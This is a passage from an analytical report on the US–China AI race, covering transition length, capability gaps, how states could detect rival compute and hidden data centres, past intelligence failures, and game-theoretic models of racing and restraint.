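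Brundage's argument that trial-and-error training would bring rapid progress has held up better than the predicted dates. This kind of training needs feedback, and mathematics offers an almost ideal form of it because a proof-checking program can confirm each step. Feedback in open-ended research is slower and vaguer, and AI is still weak there in the tests above. Brundage's larger prediction that AGI on computers will arrive by the end of 2027 is still open. The AI Futures Project puts the probability of a similar milestone at 35–65%, which suggests that Brundage's view is no longer unusual.

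### How long the transition lasts

Whether a lead is large or small depends on how long the transition period lasts. If a follower is six months behind and the transition takes three months, the leader finishes before the follower starts. If the transition takes ten years, the follower stays close behind throughout, and both sides have time to negotiate. Pruet and colleagues' argument about early attacks depends on the length of the transition, because the weaker state in their example has the most reason to attack when it expects a sudden jump.

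Gan uses an illustrative figure of 18 months from the AI Futures Project. The 18 months start when AI can automate machine learning engineering, somewhat before it can automate research as a whole, so the transition period as this report defines it would be shorter. Progress in Gan's model speeds up as AI improves and compute grows. The leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three months to cover the second, so a government that waited until the leader was halfway would have used five sixths of the time.

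Forecasters have little evidence about how long the transition would take, since nobody has been through one. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* includes the time developers need to retrain models with each new algorithm, which was previously left out, and this makes very fast transitions less likely. But its model still omits the possibility that AI also speeds up the design and production of chips. One author thinks that including this would make transitions of five years or more quite unlikely. The same author allows for unknown bottlenecks by giving a 25% chance that the transition cannot take less than six months. Proposals to threaten sabotage depend heavily on how long an intelligence recursion would last, which is a related point of dispute.

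### The gap between American and Chinese models

Analysts need a common scale to express the gap between rivals in months. One such scale is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The gap is the time since the leader first reached the follower's best score. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. At that rate, a follower at 156 would be about four months behind.

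Four months is also roughly the gap between American and Chinese models that the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* cites from an analysis using Epoch's index. The update says the true gap was probably larger, because a four-month gap would have meant that China already had a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, and there was no sign of one. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in the spring the Chinese company DeepSeek placed its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models, though DeepSeek is not a neutral judge of its own product.

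A lag in months can also hide a change in the capability gap. If the leader had been gaining 30 points a year instead of 15, a five-point gap would be a lag of only two months, and a follower four months behind would be ten points behind instead of five. Gan's model shows how extreme this could become during a transition. Its capability scale runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, when the leader has AI that outperforms every human expert. For a follower that always stays exactly six months behind, solving the model's equation gives a gap of 0.06 at the start and 0.71 at the end, when the follower is less than a third of the way along the scale.

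Another weakness of published comparisons is that they cover only the models outsiders can test. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and these were behind the acceleration that METR found. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the underlying rate of progress had not changed. That argument is hard to believe once the internal models are included.

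The size of the error depends on how long each side holds its models back. The gap between the best internal models is roughly the gap between released models, plus the leader's holding time, minus the follower's. Suppose American companies lead by four months in released models. If they hold a model for five months before release and Chinese companies hold theirs for one, the internal gap is eight months. If the holding times are reversed, there is no internal gap. The first case may look more plausible today, given what METR found at Anthropic, but there is no comparable investigation of a Chinese laboratory. If a government ordered its companies to keep their best models secret, the released gap would also become a less reliable guide to the internal gap.

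A leader can stop without losing its lead for as long as its follower needs to catch up, and even a perfect measure of calendar lag does not give this catch-up time. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to reach a leader that has halted, because at first about 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, the same follower needs only 4.4 months. If a president assumed that a six-month lead allows a six-month pause, the pause would be shorter than it could be in the first case and too long in the second.

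China seems closer to the first case. The AI Futures Project still considers 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute, though it admits it doesn't have a good sense of the current figure. However, Gan chose the catch-up time to match a scenario and did not estimate it from Chinese data. A rival could also remove the lag at once by stealing the leader's best model, but it might be able to run far fewer copies. Brundage expects other states to stay close behind the United States because of such theft, limited mainly by the compute they have for adapting and running the systems.

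### From capability to power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think analysts pay too little attention to what happens after a capability exists. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations learn to use them. Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster research does not make a hospital rewrite its procedures any sooner. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

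Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applies a similar idea to competition between states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that spreading a general-purpose technology throughout the economy matters more to a state's rise than inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits this largely to the wide use of machine tools and to an education system that trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. By this standard, a four-month gap between the best American and Chinese models is weak evidence of which country will gain more power from AI, and the number of firms and engineers able to use a slightly older model would be a better indicator.

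If this view is right, a rival's breakthrough is much less of an emergency. The four-month response window in the earlier example grows to 40 months if the rival also needs three years to turn the capability into working weapons.

The delay probably varies by use, though. A navy has to buy ships, train crews and change its doctrine, but using an AI to break into computer networks requires much less preparation. Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. A state could use that ability within days of getting the model, so the window for cyberattacks might stay close to four months.

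The delay between developing an AI capability and using it may be shortest in AI research. A laboratory can use a new model to help develop its successor as soon as training ends, without persuading any customer or regulator, and Anthropic's staff were already using unreleased models in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that factories and hospitals will adopt AI slowly, even if the transition inside a few laboratories is quick. The best support for applying their view to laboratories is AI's weak performance on open-ended research. If that weakness lasts, laboratories will still depend on people to do this research, which will slow the transition.

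## What states can see of each other's AI progress

A foreign intelligence service would have had to detect Anthropic's acceleration without the internal data that METR saw, and even specialists had not expected the acceleration. thezvi notes that METR's team had not foreseen much acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. ETV Bharat reproduces McCandlish's explanation that most research happens inside the leading laboratories, so outsiders struggle to judge its pace.

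A government watching a rival wants to know whether an AI project exists, how much compute it has, what capability it has reached and what purpose it serves. The government's information on each point may range from roughly right to badly wrong, and may be a week or a year old. The rival may see more or less than the government does, and either side may misjudge how much the other has seen.

A satellite image reveals a new data centre, and analysts can estimate its compute from the power and cooling equipment. But the same building could run a shopping site, serve a chatbot to millions of people or train a military model. Epoch AI, which maps large data centres, warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much. AI companies rent compute from other firms and sometimes keep these deals secret.

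Even a state with access to a rival's model might not be able to tell what it is for. Vaynman and Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues that nuclear technology has its own visible infrastructure, whereas civilian and military AI often work in the same way. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or an army exploit them.

### Buildings and electricity

Satellite images work best for tracking construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with the builder's announcements. In April 2025 the builder reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning,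 so a state that knows where to look should get months of warning that a rival is adding compute.

Estimates for a finished site are much rougher. Analysts count the cooling units to estimate how much heat the site could remove, and therefore how much power it could use. For xAI's Colossus in Memphis, this method gave 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. Ordinary images can't show the number or type of chips inside, and parked cars are often the only sign of activity. Scher and Thiergart (2025) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that infrared images may help show whether a site is running, because a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. They doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from other kinds.

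All this assumes that somebody has found the site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a site can be before it blends in with other buildings. They measure size in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an observer sees from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual on such a small building |
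| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The 10 MW limit rests on a single study, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they would face states that deliberately hide their cooling equipment.

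Electricity records could help a state find a rival's data centres, because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night. However, the rival's power companies would have to hand over the records. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw power this way, and the United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines.

When many ordinary buildings resemble the few that hide AI chips, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10,000 buildings have the right size and power supply, and ten of them hide AI chips. A test that detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Analysts would need another source, such as a defector or a sales record, to tell which alarms were correct.

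### Chips

Counting chips as they leave the factory avoids much of this search. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to their owners. Epoch had located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it had looked only for large sites.

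Even a concentrated chip industry loses track of some chips. *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP, says that TSMC helped produce more than three million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) for Chinese AI efforts, some of them in violation of American rules. Huawei also stockpiled restricted components before the controls took effect.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025. It approaches the number from two directions:

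- Indictments and news reports describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that left legitimate supply chains or went missing. Epoch assumed that the authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of all such diversion (90% interval 10–80%) and allowed for false allegations and failed deliveries. This gave a median of about 530,000.
- Reporters had also counted sellers in China's grey market and described the size of their deals. Multiplying sellers by sales, and adding chips that bypass these sellers, gave about 700,000.

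The combined median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million more from legal imports and domestic production, so its total could be between 1.5 and 2.8 million given the uncertainty about smuggling alone. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the total an unanswered question. It tried to count every chip China had acquired, and separately to work out how many Chinese models would need.

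Chip counts also leave out compute that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, a practice American rules generally allow. Evidence also arrives slowly. In the largest smuggling case, the public indictment came long after the US government decided to hold shipments to one buyer.

### What laboratories release

Released models are the best public evidence of capability, because anyone can test them. A government can use a common scale, such as the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), to compare its best model with a rival's without anyone's permission.

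States can learn more about a foreign model when its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because others can then run it on their own machines. A foreign laboratory can remove the safeguards, test the model for dangerous skills and measure how much compute it needs to run. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) counts China's open models as an advantage for American intelligence. However, the weights reveal little about how the developer trained the model, and nothing about any better model it may be working on.

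The delay between internal use and release varies greatly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months after it finished training the model. The oldest of Anthropic's unreleased models was at least three months old when METR published its report in November 2026. A company may also announce a model but restrict access to it. Lohn told a US commission in April 2026 that China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos to learn what the model could do, because outsiders could not try it (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*).

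Holding a model for a few months before release matters most during a fast transition. If a laboratory holds a model for four months and outsiders need another month to test it thoroughly, a rival learns of the advance after five months. That is less than a third of an 18-month transition but five-sixths of a six-month one.

Companies may wait longer to release models as the stakes rise. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company whose AI is improving rapidly might hide this to avoid nationalisation. But companies may need customers' interactions to train powerful models, which would force them to keep releasing. This objection is weaker if companies build automated researchers mainly for their own use.

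### People and spies

Changes in where researchers work or whether they publish can reveal that a project has become important. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. An analyst today could watch for AI researchers who stop publishing or move to a government site. But AI researchers often change jobs for money, and companies now keep many methods secret for commercial reasons, so silence is weaker evidence than it was in 1942. Only two of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review include monitoring where researchers work.

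Spies can learn things that the other sources can't show, such as what an unreleased model can do and what a government plans to do with it. They may also succeed more often against the United States than against China. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that attackers could steal or spy on models in the leading American data centres. According to AI Frontiers, American agencies would have more trouble infiltrating Chinese laboratories, partly because China places fewer limits on domestic surveillance.

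Public information is also lopsided. The hub described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 of the largest AI data centres at launch, all in the United States. American companies announce building projects to investors, and American courts publish smuggling cases. China probably knows more about American facilities than the United States knows about Chinese ones, but the United States can examine the published weights of many leading Chinese models.

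Espionage can reassure a state about a rival's progress, but a state that steals a model to find out how good it is also gets the model. The rival can't easily tell whether the thief wanted information or an advantage, and will probably assume it was an advantage.

### How large a project a state could hide

Chip records limit the size of a hidden project. Koopmanschap and Barten think that analysts could identify the owners of many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch had not traced, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100-equivalents in one place would draw roughly 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. To keep every site under 10 MW, a state would have to spread the chips over at least 100 sites and get them to work together, and staff at any of these sites might reveal the project.

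Smaller projects are easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also say that it is very uncertain how much active concealment could hide.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers an extreme case, a hidden undersea data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The main obstacle to running one is maintenance, because large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on repair. Heat would reveal the site only in very shallow or calm water, so the paper recommends combining several detection methods, such as listening for noise. Underground sites would be much easier to maintain, and builders could disguise the digging as mining.

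The AI Futures Project has estimated how much compute China could divert before an agreement with the United States, assuming that China starts a year in advance and both governments act competently. A comment on *Additional Research for Plan A* gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute diverted without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not accounting for later detection. The group says its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that considerable uncertainty remains.

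*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports a calculation that a project with the hidden 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This depends on the agreement also slowing the discovery of better algorithms, which could leak to the hidden project. The project would also have to stay hidden throughout. If the United States had a 20% chance of finding it each year, the project would have about an 11% chance of staying secret for ten years. With a 5% annual chance of discovery, that would rise to 60%. These rates are illustrative, but they show why limiting a hidden project's speed is worthwhile even if detection is unreliable.

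In a race without an agreement, a state has less need to hide its data centres. It can train its best model in one that everyone knows about and keep the result secret. Outsiders then have to infer what the model can do from the compute they can see.

### Compute as a guide to capability

This inference failed badly in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 performed close to the best American reasoning models, although DeepSeek had far less infrastructure than its American competitors. According to a Cipher Brief report quoted in AI Frontiers, senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, which suggested that the intelligence agencies had given no warning of DeepSeek's achievement.

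DeepSeek hid very little before it released R1. It offered a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, and in December it published a technical report on V3, the model underlying R1. According to that report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. A cluster that size is below the 10,000-chip level at which satellites reliably find data centres, so imagery might well have missed it. But anyone who read the report and tried the preview could have anticipated R1, so the failure to do so was mostly due to inattention.

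Part of R1's capability may also have come from American models. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* recounts reports that OpenAI found evidence of distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. The institute campaigns for a tougher policy on China, and the reports don't establish how much distillation helped. But copying a capability takes less compute than developing it, so chip counts will underestimate what a company that does this can do.

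American laboratories have also made large gains without using more compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders had to guess because, as McCandlish says in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons.

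Kaplan also published figures on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures its prediction errors, so a lower figure is better. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, gives these results for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
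|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 did best in pretraining but scored 12 points below o3. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training done after pretraining. A spy who learned only how well each model did in pretraining would have ranked GPT-4.5 first.

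Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so observers have to detect smaller amounts of it. Estimates of the reduction vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the efficiency gain at about sixfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version objects that this result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used unusually large amounts of compute for the capability they achieved.

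Suppose training a dangerous model takes 360,000 chips today. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a state with the latest methods could train an equally capable model on 10,000 chips two years from now. A system that reliably finds only sites with more than 10,000 chips would then miss the project. The state would reach that point in about 16 months if efficiency improved 16-fold a year, and in less than 11 months at 60-fold. At threefold, an older estimate, it would take more than three years.

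An algorithm can also stay secret for a long time. Pruet and colleagues recall that researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography years before academics did. GCHQ did not acknowledge this until 1997, more than two decades later. The discovery took a few mathematicians and no equipment that a satellite could have photographed.

Compute is still useful evidence. Running millions of AI researchers or serving a large economy takes a lot of chips whatever the algorithm, and McCandlish agrees that compute remains an important basis for AI development. A state with very few chips probably can't sustain a fast intelligence recursion, at least until efficiency improves further. Compute is much less useful for ranking the leading states. Anthropic, which supports controls on chip exports, says that democracies have a substantial lead in compute but that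 Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model intelligence.

### How well intelligence judged earlier weapons programmes

Governments have spent decades estimating the progress of rivals' secret weapons. Four well-known cases involved large errors.

| Programme | Estimate | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | In 1942 many Allied scientists feared that Germany was ahead | Germany decided in 1942 not to try to build a bomb during the war |
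| Soviet atomic bomb | In July 1949 American intelligence expected a bomb most probably in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest | The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949 |
| Soviet long-range missiles | In August 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 by about 1962 | It had about four launchers ready in 1961 |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | In October 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq had restarted its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if left unchecked | Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 |

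These cases show which kinds of evidence misled intelligence agencies, but not how often the agencies are wrong, because people remember intelligence failures better than successes.

The Allies knew that Germany had excellent physicists, uranium and access to heavy water from Norway. They knew less about what the German government had decided. Firm evidence came in November 1944, when an American scientific mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress the Germans had made towards an atomic bomb. AI analysts could likewise mistake chips and talent for proof of a crash programme.

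The Soviet test itself was easy to detect. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust on 3 September 1949, five days after the explosion, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Yet on 20 September a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union had learned much more about the American project through spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Unlike a nuclear test, training and testing an AI model can have no effect outside the building, so a laboratory could use the model for months before anyone else had reason to look.

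The missile gap dispute over Soviet missiles is the most encouraging case for satellite monitoring. In June 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. By September, after studying more satellite photographs, it had cut the estimate to 10 to 25. Long-range missiles were easy to count because they needed large launch sites, and more missiles meant more military power. Large data centres are about as easy to count, but counting them reveals less about what the models inside can do.

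The missile gap also shows why it matters whether each side knows what the other knows. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had exaggerated his country's missile force for years. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, gave a speech that made clear the Americans knew they were ahead. The number of missiles had not changed, but the Soviet bluff no longer worked. Many historians think this was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year.

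The CIA knew that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes but misjudged their purpose, thinking they were for enriching uranium. Experts at the US Department of Energy considered them better suited to artillery rockets, and investigators later confirmed that they were for rockets. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found a larger nuclear programme than expected, which made analysts reluctant to underestimate Iraq again. Analysts also took Iraq's history of concealment as a sign that it still had something to hide. The same errors would be easier to make with AI, because AI chips have far more uses than aluminium tubes and companies have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy.

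Governments have more open evidence about AI than they had about any of these programmes, because companies publish models, prices and test results. But they may have less time to correct a mistake. The Allies took more than two years to confirm that Germany was not building a bomb, and the United States took about three years to revise its missile estimate. An 18-month transition would be over before corrections that slow were made.

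## How the expected arrival date changes the incentive to race

A government that expects AGI in two years doesn't necessarily have more reason to race than one that expects it in twenty. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a small mathematical model from RAND in which the incentive also depends on what a government gains from racing before AGI arrives. The paper defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or an army.

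Two countries each choose between baseline development and accelerated development, which is faster but puts less effort into reducing risks. One of the two is certain to develop AGI first. Four quantities set the payoffs in the simplest version:

- *A* is the value of developing AGI first.
- *B* is the value of coming second and adopting the rival's technology.
- *c* is the cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates, for instance from misuse, loss of control or a war.
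- *x* is the chance that a baseline country still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.

Countries that choose the same speed have equal chances of coming first. Suppose *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.25 and *c* = 1. If both hold back, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance of coming first, so its expected payoff is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7.

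| Payoffs (Country 1 first) | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating alone improves a country's odds, which adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) = 2 points to its payoff, while *c* subtracts only 1. If *c* is 3 instead, accelerating alone yields 5 and holding back together still yields 6, so the race becomes a coordination game.

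A forum essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives a similar threshold from the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If "doom" is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dilemma becomes a coordination game once that chance exceeds 10%. Neither this calculation nor RAND's includes an arrival date, but they differ on what happens if both sides hold back. The essay assumes that nothing happens, whereas in the RAND model AGI arrives anyway.

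### Turning a forecast into a chance per round

Abraham and colleagues add time by dividing the race into rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, in which case the countries collect an interim benefit from ordinary AI progress and play another round. *C* is each country's interim benefit when both hold back, and *F* is the benefit to a country that accelerates alone. In the simpler version of this game, each country picks one speed and keeps it until AGI arrives.

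On average, *p*/(1 − *p*) rounds pass without AGI. Holding back together is therefore worth 0.5(*A* + *B*) plus *C* times that number. Accelerating alone changes the final payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c* and replaces *C* with *F*. Mutual restraint is stable if neither country gains by accelerating alone, which requires

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

With the numbers above, the second bracket equals 1. Suppose each round lasts a year and restraint earns a quarter of a point more per round, so *C* − *F* = 0.25. For restraint to hold, (1 − *p*)/*p* must then be below 0.25, which means *p* must be above 0.8.

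Forecasters usually give a median arrival date, which has to be converted into *p*, the chance that another year passes without arrival. If that chance is the same every year and the median is *n* years away, then *p*^*n* = 0.5, so *p* = 0.5^(1/*n*).

| Median wait for AGI | *p* | Average years without AGI | Extra interim benefit from restraint | Is restraint stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.71 | 2.4 | 0.60 | No |
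| Five years | 0.87 | 6.7 | 1.68 | Yes |

The extra interim benefit has to exceed the one point that a country gains at the end by accelerating alone. The break-even median arrival time is about 3.1 years, and some forecasts made in 2026 are shorter than that while others are longer.

A value of *p* is hard to interpret without knowing the length of a round. A monthly *p* of 0.8 would put the median only about three months away. If an analyst switches to monthly rounds and also divides *C* − *F* by twelve, the break-even median falls only from 3.1 years to 2.8.

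The constant chance of arrival is a bigger simplification. It implies that after five years without AGI, the median arrival date is still five years away. Most forecasters would expect the chance to rise as the technology improves, and Abraham and colleagues list the fixed *p* among the model's limitations. If the expected wait shrank from five years to two, an agreement that was stable when the countries signed it would become unstable, even if the payoffs stayed the same.

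### When a nearer date favours restraint

Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. This holds in the example because restraint earns more points each year before AGI arrives. But if *c* = 3 and *C* − *F* = −0.25, a country accelerating alone earns a quarter of a point more each year and loses a point when AGI arrives. Restraint then requires *p* below 0.8, so it is easier to sustain when AGI is more likely to arrive in a given year. If the median arrival time is two years, a country that accelerates gains an average of 0.60 extra points before losing 1, so it does better to hold back. If the median is five years, it gains an average of 1.68, which outweighs the loss.

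With *A*, *B* and *x* as before, there are four cases:

| | Restraint pays more in the meantime | Racing pays more in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| *c* below 2 | Restraint is stable only if AGI is far off | Restraint is never stable |
| *c* above 2 | Restraint is always stable | Restraint is stable only if AGI is near |

The claim that distant AGI favours cooperation is therefore right only in the top left case. Abraham and colleagues don't estimate the interim benefits of racing, which could plausibly be positive or negative. A country that accelerates may get better products and weapons sooner than its rival. But research uses chips that could otherwise serve customers, and hasty development can cause accidents that put customers off. Brundage's evidence that companies shorten testing to keep up with competitors suggests that they benefit from racing in the meantime, although a government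 might see its own interests differently.

The size of a lead also matters. If *A* rises from 10 to 30, accelerating alone improves the final payoff by 7 points before costs. With *c* = 1 and *C* − *F* = 0.25, restraint then needs *p* above 0.96, which corresponds to a median arrival time of about 17 years.

### Punishing a country that cheats

The analysis so far assumes that each country keeps to one speed. If countries can react to each other, each can threaten to punish the other for accelerating. Abraham and colleagues analyse a grim trigger strategy, in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently.

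This threat can sustain restraint where fixed strategies cannot. Suppose *c* = 1 again, and a country's interim benefit is 1 a year if both hold back, 1.25 if it accelerates alone and 0.75 if both accelerate. Accelerating alone now brings a country more than mutual restraint, both in the meantime and at the end, so restraint is never stable with fixed strategies. With the grim trigger it can be, because a country that cheats keeps its advantage only until its rival reacts.

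| Median wait for AGI | Value of holding back | Value of cheating if the rival reacts after one year | Value of cheating if the rival reacts after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 8.41 | 7.75 | 8.88 |
| Five years | 12.73 | 10.74 | 11.87 |

The delay before a rival reacts includes the time it needs to detect the cheating. If the median wait is two years, restraint holds with a one-year delay but not a three-year one, whereas a five-year median wait sustains it with either delay. The break-even delay happens to equal the median wait for these payoffs, but other payoffs would change it. Abraham and colleagues argue more generally that punishment works only if countries can detect that a rival isn't cooperating.

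*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar effect in a game between two companies. Each company can change its speed at any time, and both risk a disaster once the leader's capabilities exceed a steadily rising safety threshold. If a company's new capabilities stay hidden longer, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive.

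That race has no finish line, so the level of danger matters more than any date. Suppose racing together would raise both companies' profits by 6% a year, while keeping pace with safety would raise them by 3%. If racing carried a constant annual disaster rate above about 3%, both would do better to keep pace with safety. But racing can remain an equilibrium at intermediate levels of risk, because neither company wants to be the only one to slow down. The paper suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China, although it models companies that care only about profit.

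Repetition doesn't always help. In Root's series of games between the United States and China, adding repeated play strengthens the incentives to compete.

The grim trigger in the example above would fail if both countries knew which round was the last. Suppose both were certain that AGI would arrive in year ten. In that year they would have no future cooperation to lose, so each would accelerate to get 7 instead of 6. Both would foresee this in year nine and accelerate then too, because holding back would no longer secure the other's restraint the following year. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so both would accelerate from the first year.

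The unravelling depends on the countries being sure of the date, because they then have no future cooperation to protect in the final year. If they instead expected AGI to have the same chance of arriving every year, they would always have some to protect. The unravelling also depends on the last round being a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* were 3, each country would prefer to hold back in year ten as long as the other did, and the threat to accelerate that year could support restraint in earlier years.

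*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds problems near the end of the race. It models AGI as an investment that competing firms can make early or late. In that model, verifying research slows the race during development but makes its final stage less stable. Under some conditions, competition also pushes firms to deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose money by doing so.

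### When racing moves the date

In the RAND model, accelerating improves a country's odds of coming first but doesn't make AGI arrive sooner. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), competitors can affect the arrival date. Three companies decide how much of their compute to use for research. When they race, they reach AI that outperforms every human expert in 18 months, as in Gan's other model. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months.

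Gan calibrated the model to make racing companies choose the 18-month pace, so only the 69-month figure is a result. That figure depends on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which falls to about 4% under the common rule. In the model, most of the haste comes from competition for commercial leadership. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so slowing alone achieves much less than a rule for all three. Gan applies the model to the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 and concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because it requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

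If racing can change the arrival date, the RAND result can shift in either direction. In the fixed-strategy game with *c* = 1, a two-year median, *C* = 1 and *F* = 0.75, restraint is worth 8.41 and accelerating alone is worth 8.81. If accelerating also shortens the median wait to 18 months, its value drops to 8.28, because the country gives up some of its interim benefits, and restraint becomes stable. An impatient government might still race to get the prize six months earlier. With a fixed *p*, impatience doesn't affect this comparison, because it reduces the value of both strategies in the same proportion.

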